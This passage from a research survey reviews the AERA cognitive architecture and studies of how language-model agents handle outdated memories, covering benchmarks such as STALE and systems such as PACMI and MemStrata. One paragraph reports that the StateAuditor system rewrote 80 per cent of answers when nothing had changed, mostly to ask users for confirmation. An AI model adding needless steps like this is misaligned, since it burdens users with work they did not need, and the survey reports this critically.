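Researchers in Reykjavik have continued the work with a program called OpenAERA. Sheikhlar and Thórisson (2024), in *Causal Generalization via Goal-Driven Analogy*, used it to control a simulated robot arm. They taught the arm to pick up a small cube with a narrow grip and a large cube with a wide one. It then had to pick up two spheres and a cylinder. It knew their sizes but had never handled those shapes.

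The original models applied only to cubes. When the arm had to pick up the large sphere, three of the four conditions for grasping the large cube still held, so the program built a new model without the shape condition. It gave this model a confidence of 3/4, the share of conditions that matched, and tested it by grasping the sphere. The arm succeeded, and Sheikhlar and Thórisson conclude that it learned that size determines the right grip. But the test was easy, because the new objects differed from the old ones in shape but not in size, so the program had no chance to make the mistake of keeping shape and dropping size.

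The paper also defines confidence as successes divided by trials, without the extra 1 in the 2013 formula. A model that has succeeded once in one trial therefore has a confidence of 1 instead of 0.5, which seems too high for an agent that expects surprises.

AERA is still weak at handling conflicts. In the 2013 design, it simulates the consequences of a possible sub-goal before committing to it, and drops it if it would defeat a more valuable goal. Yet Eberding, Thompson and Thórisson write in *Argument-Driven Planning & Autonomous Explanation Generation* (2024) that AERA "currently doesn't handle multiple conflicting goals" or competing ways to achieve them. They propose adding a form of argumentation related to Dung's, which would also help the system find contradictions in its own knowledge.

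In their example, an agent walking along a path to fetch water sees a dark shape that could be a snake. The possible snake is an argument against walking on. The agent throws a stone to see whether the shape moves, and continues if it doesn't. It only has to address the new objection and can keep the rest of its plan, which saves computation when time is short. Eberding and colleagues had adapted software for displaying such arguments, but the paper contains no test of how well AERA plans with them.

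*The Holon System* (Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel, 2022) shares two authors with the 2013 reports but describes a different system, one meant to respond at once when its task or surroundings change. The paper sets out principles and gives no experimental results.

In mid-2026, OpenAERA's *Welcome to AERA* still described the architecture as under development. It also called AERA the only implemented system that achieves "bounded recursive self-improvement". The tests, which involved an interview and grasping a few objects, are far too limited to support that claim. Most of the work listed in OpenAERA's *Publications* comes from Reykjavik University and its partner institute, so there is little independent evidence.

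Outside surveys mostly describe AERA or predict what it might do. *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (2023) explains its models and notes that the first version relied on learning by observation. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) names AERA, NARS and Hyperon as architectures that "stand to shine" as autonomous agents. Checking that forecast would require a test in a changing environment, run by people who did not build AERA.

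## Do language-model agents notice when what they remember is out of date?

Often they don't. In tests from 2026, language-model agents regularly relied on outdated memories, sometimes after retrieving newer ones that contradicted them. A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, such as GPT or Claude, to decide what to say or do. The model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so the agent stores notes outside it and adds some of them to the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers.

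### Why similarity does not show which memory is current

Agents usually choose the notes by retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The agent splits its past conversations into short passages, and a second model turns each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a question arrives, the agent turns it into a vector too and adds to the prompt the few passages whose vectors are most similar to the question's.

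Similarity depends on what a passage is about, not on whether it is still true. The stored statements "the east lift works" and "the east lift is out of order" are both close to the question "can I take the east lift?" Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, measured this on 98 pairs of statements. Contradictory pairs had an average similarity of 0.81, and paraphrased pairs had 0.80. This is because changing a detail, such as a port number from 8000 to 8080, alters a sentence less than rephrasing it does. An agent therefore can't use a similarity threshold to decide whether a new statement repeats an old one or replaces it. Only 22 of the pairs were contradictory, but the explanation should apply to many other facts.

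*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested retrieval on 468 real facts that had changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rides for. The agent had stored every version and had to find the current one. Similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53 per cent of the questions. Putting the later of the two most similar passages first reduced this to 5 per cent. However, the old version usually remained among the five passages the agent retrieved, so the model would still read both.

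### What happens when the model reads both versions

In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of leaving an outdated statement in the prompt. They gave two models numbered statements and told them that higher-numbered statements were newer and replaced lower-numbered ones. They tested each of 74 questions with two prompts. One contained the current statement and three unrelated ones, and the other replaced one of the unrelated statements with the outdated one.

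Qwen2.5-7B and the larger Qwen3-14B answered every question correctly when the prompt contained the current statement and only unrelated ones. Accuracy fell to 44.6 per cent for Qwen2.5 and 87.8 per cent for Qwen3 when the prompt also included the outdated statement, and all 50 wrong answers gave the outdated value. When Poikarayil and colleagues raised the limit on retrieved text from 64 to 512 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), Qwen2.5's accuracy on 100 questions fell from 45 to 32 per cent, although the newest statement was in the prompt every time.

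The test used invented facts, which may exaggerate the effect. One pair of statements names the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* first as Pierre Beaumarchais and later as Thomas Kyd. The outdated answer is true and the models probably learned it in training, so some of their errors may reflect a preference for familiar facts.

A rational agent would weigh a statement's date against the reliability of its source. *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tested how models do this in 150 scenarios. In one, a calendar lists a meeting in Room B, but a stored note gives Room A. Without the note, the models chose correctly at least 98 per cent of the time. The researchers then made the note look increasingly trustworthy, for example by giving it a later date than the calendar entry. In a separate experiment, they varied the note's date, label, source and position independently.

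| Qwen3 model (billions of parameters) | Followed a plain old note | Followed the most misleading note | Effect of a newer date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 19% | 63% | +26 points |
| 1.7 | 0% | 72% | +15 points |
| 4 | 0% | 93% | +52 points |
| 8 | 0% | 100% | +56 points |

The larger models ignored an ordinary old note but were easier than the smaller models to mislead with a false date. They could read the dates correctly, and dating the note one day later than the calendar was enough to change their answers.

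This may not be irrational, since trusting the more recent of two statements is a sensible default. The date also stopped having this effect when Hu and Ramachandran labelled the note as a note. The result is therefore better evidence that these models rely on surface cues than that they can't revise their beliefs, and it covers only small models. Adding information about each statement helped all four models, but the two smallest did well only when the conflict had been resolved before they saw it.

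### Changes that nobody announces

In these tests the new statement directly contradicts the old one, but in conversation people often mention a change without saying which earlier statements it affects. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark for such cases. It contains 400 scenarios on more than 100 everyday topics and places each scenario in a conversation history of up to 150,000 tokens.

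Half of the scenarios involve two statements about the same attribute. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later talks about signing a lease in Portland. In the other half, a change in one attribute affects another. For example, a user says they cycle to work and months later mentions a broken leg, without referring to cycling.

Each scenario comes with three questions, which makes 1,200 in total. The best model that Chao and colleagues tested, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave these results:

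| Kind of question | Example | Same attribute | Another attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about the old belief directly | Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% |
| Presupposes the old belief | As the user cycles daily, how should they maintain the bike? | 30% | 14% |
| Depends on the change without mentioning it | How should I commute this week? | 71% | 55% |

Its overall score was 55.2 per cent. Qwen3.5-27B came second among the plain models with 31.3 per cent, and GPT-5.4 scored 15.7 per cent.

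The gap between 92 and 30 per cent shows that the model could often work out that a belief was outdated but didn't do so when the question took the belief for granted. A good answer to a question that presupposes daily cycling would at least mention the leg injury, even if the question itself could be taken as evidence that the leg has healed. The grading looked for signs that the model was aware of the conflict.

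Some scenarios treat a defeasible conclusion as certain. In one, a user who lives in Portland later finds a bark scorpion, driven indoors by dry heat, in a boot. The expected conclusion is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be travelling. Human experts reviewed all the scenarios, and the language model that graded the answers agreed with human graders 95.8 per cent of the time. But agreement about grades doesn't show that every expected conclusion is justified, so a perfect score may not be a sensible goal.

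### From finding the new evidence to acting on it

Chao and colleagues also tested five existing memory systems, all using the older model GPT-4o-mini. The model alone scored 8.7 per cent, and only LightMem improved on that, scoring 17.8 per cent.

LightMem's main problem was using new evidence rather than finding it. It found the new evidence for 77.5 per cent of the questions that asked directly about the old belief or presupposed it. Even when it had that evidence, it failed 56 per cent of the direct questions and 99 per cent of those that presupposed the old belief.

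LightMem's errors began when it stored the new evidence. At this step, it retrieves the three most relevant entries and decides whether to update any of them. The outdated entry was among the three in 60.5 per cent of cases, but LightMem marked it for an update in only 3.3 per cent of those cases. Overall, it flagged about one outdated entry in fifty and left the rest in memory beside the new evidence.

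CUPMEM, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, tries to settle such conflicts before anyone asks a question:

1. It picks out possible changes in each new conversation, such as "the user has broken a leg".
2. It looks for older entries that the change might affect. It searches the same category, such as health, and related ones, such as commuting, and also checks a few entries from the rest of its memory.
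3. A language model decides whether to keep each entry, mark it as stale, replace it, or mark its current value as unknown.
4. When a question arrives, the answering model treats active entries as current facts and stale ones as history. An "unknown" mark prevents it from falling back on the old value.

CUPMEM raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7 to 68.0 per cent. On questions that presupposed the old belief, the model scored 78 per cent with CUPMEM for changes to the same attribute and 75 per cent for changes to another, up from zero on both without it.

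CUPMEM was weak on questions that didn't mention the change, scoring only 32 and 43 per cent, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every question in STALE concerns a belief that has changed, so the overall score doesn't penalise a system for treating memories that are still correct as out of date.

### Checking the answer before sending it

A weekend plan can assume that the user lives in Seattle without naming the city. Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, found that unstated assumptions like this are hard to catch when outdated. When they used GPT-5.5 to check the claims in draft answers, it found the outdated belief in 88 per cent of drafts for direct questions, all drafts for questions that presupposed the belief, and only 38 per cent of drafts for questions that didn't mention the change.

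StateAuditor therefore also starts from the memory. It lists what has changed about the user and tests whether the draft answer fits each current value. To build the list, a language model proposes changes and supports each with one quotation for the old value and one for the new. Ordinary code then checks that both quotations are in memory and that the one for the new value is more recent. A language model rewrites the answer if necessary.

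In August 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 39.5 per cent on STALE with retrieval alone, and StateAuditor raised this to 73.6 per cent. These scores cannot be compared with Gemini's 55.2 per cent, because Claude saw only a selection of the history and a different model graded its answers. Both tests also predate the strongest models of late 2026, so neither score should count as the current state of the art.

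The code that checks the quotations made little difference to accuracy, which was 73.3 per cent with the check and 74.0 per cent without it in a test on 100 scenarios. The check can confirm that one statement is later than another, but not that the later statement replaces the earlier one.

StateAuditor can also be too cautious. In a separate test, it rewrote 80 per cent of the answers when nothing had changed, mostly to ask the user to confirm something. When Sun and He allowed it only to repair outdated assumptions, it rewrote 3 per cent, and its score on STALE fell only slightly, to 72.3 per cent. The restricted version seems better for an assistant that people use every day.

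### Truth maintenance with text memories

An outdated memory may already have led to other conclusions. Truth maintenance systems deal with this by recording what each belief depends on, and Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, apply the idea to memories written in ordinary language. (This is Yiqi Wang, not the designer of NARS.) PACMI, which they presented in October 2026, gives each memory one of four states:

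- **Active:** the agent can use the memory for questions about the present.
- **Needs verification:** something that supported the memory has changed.
- **Historical only:** the agent keeps the memory mainly for questions about the past.
- **Superseded:** newer evidence has replaced the memory.

When new evidence arrives, a language model decides which memories the evidence directly replaces, and PACMI marks them as superseded. PACMI then follows the links from these memories. A memory supported by a superseded one becomes "needs verification", and a decision that used that memory becomes "historical only". If several paths lead to the same memory, it gets whichever state is furthest from "active".

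After the notice, PACMI would mark three items in the hospital robot's memory: "the east lift works" as superseded, "the parcel can arrive by 9:40" as needing verification, and "send the parcel by the east lift" as historical. PACMI never deletes the text, so it can still answer questions about what the robot had planned.

The states affect how PACMI ranks memories during retrieval. For a question about the present, it adds 0.12 to the score of an active memory and subtracts 0.22 from that of a superseded one. It also checks whether the question assumes something outdated and, if so, gives the answering model both the old and the new fact.

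Wang and colleagues tested PACMI on 100 cases with three questions each. It answered 99 per cent correctly, compared with 90 per cent for a system modelled on A-MEM. The entire difference came from questions with outdated assumptions, where PACMI made 3 errors and the other system made 29. Another system, which rewrote old memories in place, correctly answered only 42 per cent of the questions about the past.

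Most of the improvement came from checking the question. Without that check, PACMI made 50 errors on the 100 questions with outdated assumptions. Without spreading changes along the links, it made 11 errors across all 300 questions instead of 3, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). Each case had only six old memories and PACMI could retrieve five passages, so the answering model usually saw the new evidence even without that step.

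Wang and colleagues acknowledge that PACMI was given the links from the benchmark's annotations and did not have to find them. Every case had the same chain of two links, so the correct states followed automatically from the links. The same model wrote and graded the answers, so the grading could have favoured some of them.

PACMI's rules are also cruder than those of a traditional truth maintenance system. Doyle's program keeps a belief as long as it has at least one valid justification. PACMI marks a memory for verification as soon as one of its supports fails, even if another is intact. It also treats a decision as historical when the claim behind it only needs checking, even though the claim may turn out to be true.

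In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) addressed two of the questions this left open. They simulated an assistant that receives 24 facts, six of them wrong, and stores yes-or-no conclusions that depend on those facts. Each wrong fact is corrected 20 steps after it arrives. After a correction, the assistant answered 90.7 per cent of questions correctly if the old conclusion was still in memory and 99.6 per cent if it had been removed. Outdated conclusions left in memory can therefore make answers less accurate, which PACMI's test was too small to show clearly.

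In this study, a language model also had to supply the links by selecting the memories that supported each conclusion. When conclusions built on one another in up to five further steps, the model's links led from a corrected fact to only about half of the conclusions that depended on it, but they reached 95 to 100 per cent of those that had become wrong. Random links of the same number and accuracy reached about two-thirds of the wrong conclusions.

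An incomplete record of premises can be enough because a conclusion may not need all of them. Suppose both lifts were working, and the robot concluded that it could take a parcel upstairs because at least one was. If it recorded only the west lift as its reason, it would not revisit this conclusion when it learned that the east lift was broken, but the conclusion would still hold. Chae and colleagues call a set of premises that guarantees a conclusion by itself a certificate. They prove that recording a certificate for each conclusion keeps the memory correct, as long as the agent calculates every conclusion correctly and uses all the premises when it recalculates one.

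This proof applies to fixed rules with known premises. Most everyday conclusions, such as whether a user would enjoy a certain restaurant, lack a complete list of premises, so an agent may still miss something when it recalculates them.

### Replacing old values with a fixed rule

MemStrata, which Yadav introduced in June 2026, checks whether two memories conflict without asking a language model. It converts each statement into a subject, a relation and a value, such as "the service", "runs on port" and "8000". If a new statement has the same subject and relation but a different value, MemStrata ends the old value's validity interval and starts one for the new value. It keeps the old value as history but doesn't retrieve it for ordinary questions.

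Yadav, whose company sells MemStrata, compared it with plain RAG in four tests on software projects. The last two columns show how often each system gave the outdated value when it had to answer every question.

| What changed | Questions | RAG correct | MemStrata correct | RAG outdated | MemStrata outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names and locations in code | 30 | 43% | 100% | 40% | 3% |
| Settings | 20 | 25% | 100% | 35% | 0% |
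| Software versions | 20 | 20% | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Programming interfaces | 20 | 40% | 95% | 35% | 0% |

The two systems performed about equally well on facts that had not changed. MemStrata was also as fast as plain RAG, at about 2.1 seconds per retrieval. Systems that used a language model to check the retrieved passages took 16 to 18 seconds.

The comparison understates how well RAG can do. Its low scores in the third column are partly due to questions it declined to answer, which is reasonable when two statements conflict and neither has a date. When it had to answer, it was right 63 to 85 per cent of the time. Yadav argues that RAG's design makes outdated answers unavoidable, but Murshed found that just sorting by date put the current version first for most facts.

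The tests also suit MemStrata's rule, because each pair of statements came from a template and differed in only one value. MemStrata recognised about 97 per cent of these changes, but only about 44 per cent in a set of less tidy sentences. Yadav excluded that set from the results because it had flaws.

The hard part is recognising that two statements are about the same thing. Murshed tested a similar rule that matched people and places by their full names. It returned the current value for 97.2 per cent of the facts when every statement used the full name. When later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", the figure fell to 16.9 per cent. Adding a list of the short forms raised it to 77.6 per cent.

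Deng and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, measured these errors by inspecting the prompt before the model wrote anything. When their system had exact information about which statements concerned the same thing, none of 1,200 prompts contained an outdated value for the fact in question, compared with 70.3 per cent when it did not use this information.

If a system misses a match, the old value stays active. With 20 per cent of matches missed, 37 per cent of prompts contained an outdated value. A false match causes the system to retire a value that is still correct, and with 20 per cent false matches, 22.5 per cent of questions lost their current value.

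On rephrased test sentences, four language models identified more matches than a simple rule did, but they produced fewer correct prompts because they sometimes merged unrelated facts. On longer conversations without a list of possible attributes, they found at most 6.2 per cent of the matches.

A replacement rule can also fail when updates arrive out of order. When Deng and Sinchaisri delivered 30 per cent of the update sequences out of order, the share of correct prompts fell by 13 percentage points. Sorting updates by the time stated in each message (valid time) instead of the time it arrived (recording time) restored the original result.

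Even with perfect matching, MemStrata's rule would miss half of the conflicts in STALE. "The user cycles to work" and "the user has broken a leg" have different relations, so the rule keeps both. It also accepts the latest value however unreliable the source, as AGM's success postulate requires. Fixed rules therefore seem best for facts with a single value and a reliable source, such as software settings, while a language model handles the rest.

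### When the world changes while the model is thinking

An agent's information can also go out of date while it is deciding what to do. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Real-Time Reasoning Gym, which tests this with three games. In Freeway, the agent crosses several lanes of traffic; in Snake, it collects apples that soon disappear; and in Overcooked, it prepares soup with a partner who acts independently.

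Most tests of language-model agents pause the environment until the model has finished. In the Gym, the game moves on after the agent has had time to generate a fixed number of tokens, from 32,000 in the easiest setting to 4,000 in the hardest. If it hasn't chosen an action by then, the agent keeps moving in the same direction or, in Overcooked, stands still. Counting tokens instead of seconds makes the results independent of the computer's speed.

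Wen and colleagues compared two kinds of agent. The fast agent used DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning, and chose an action at every step. The slow agent used DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, and planned several moves at once. Scores ran from 0 to 1.

The fast agent's average score fell from 0.89 in easy games to 0.15 in difficult ones, where it rarely looked far enough ahead. The slow agent scored 0.92 when it had plenty of time and 0.05 under the greatest time pressure. In one game of Snake, it was still reasoning about a position from two steps earlier, and it crashed into a wall when it eventually carried out the outdated plan.

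AgileThinker runs a slow model and a fast model at the same time. The slow model keeps working on a plan. Near the end of each step, the fast model looks at the current state of the game, reads the slow model's unfinished reasoning and chooses an action. The fast model's prompt includes the turn on which that reasoning began and a warning that the advice may no longer fit. The fast model can therefore treat the plan as a belief formed at a known time, which it can drop if the game has changed.

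AgileThinker scored 0.50 in the difficult games and 0.58 under the greatest time pressure, far more than the fast agent and the slow agent respectively. It also did best in a test that used real time instead of token counts:

| Game | AgileThinker | Fast model only | Slow model only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Freeway | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Snake | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

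AgileThinker kept most of its advantage in a test with limited computing capacity, where its two models ran concurrently instead of fully in parallel, so the extra computing power needed to run them in parallel probably doesn't explain most of the improvement. It scored 0.72 in Freeway, 0.58 in Snake and 0.85 in Overcooked, compared with 0.32, 0.49 and 0.37 for the better of the single-model agents.

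Combining the fast and slow models doesn't always help. With the longest time limit, the slow agent beat AgileThinker in Snake, 0.96 to 0.83. With the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 in difficult games and only 4,000 tokens per step, the fast agent did slightly better than AgileThinker in Freeway and Overcooked. The slow model probably had too little time to produce anything useful.

The Gym's version of real time is also slow. In the test that used a clock, the world moved one step every six minutes, about as long as DeepSeek's service took to generate 8,000 tokens. At that speed, AgileThinker could help the hospital robot plan its morning deliveries but not avoid a trolley in the corridor.
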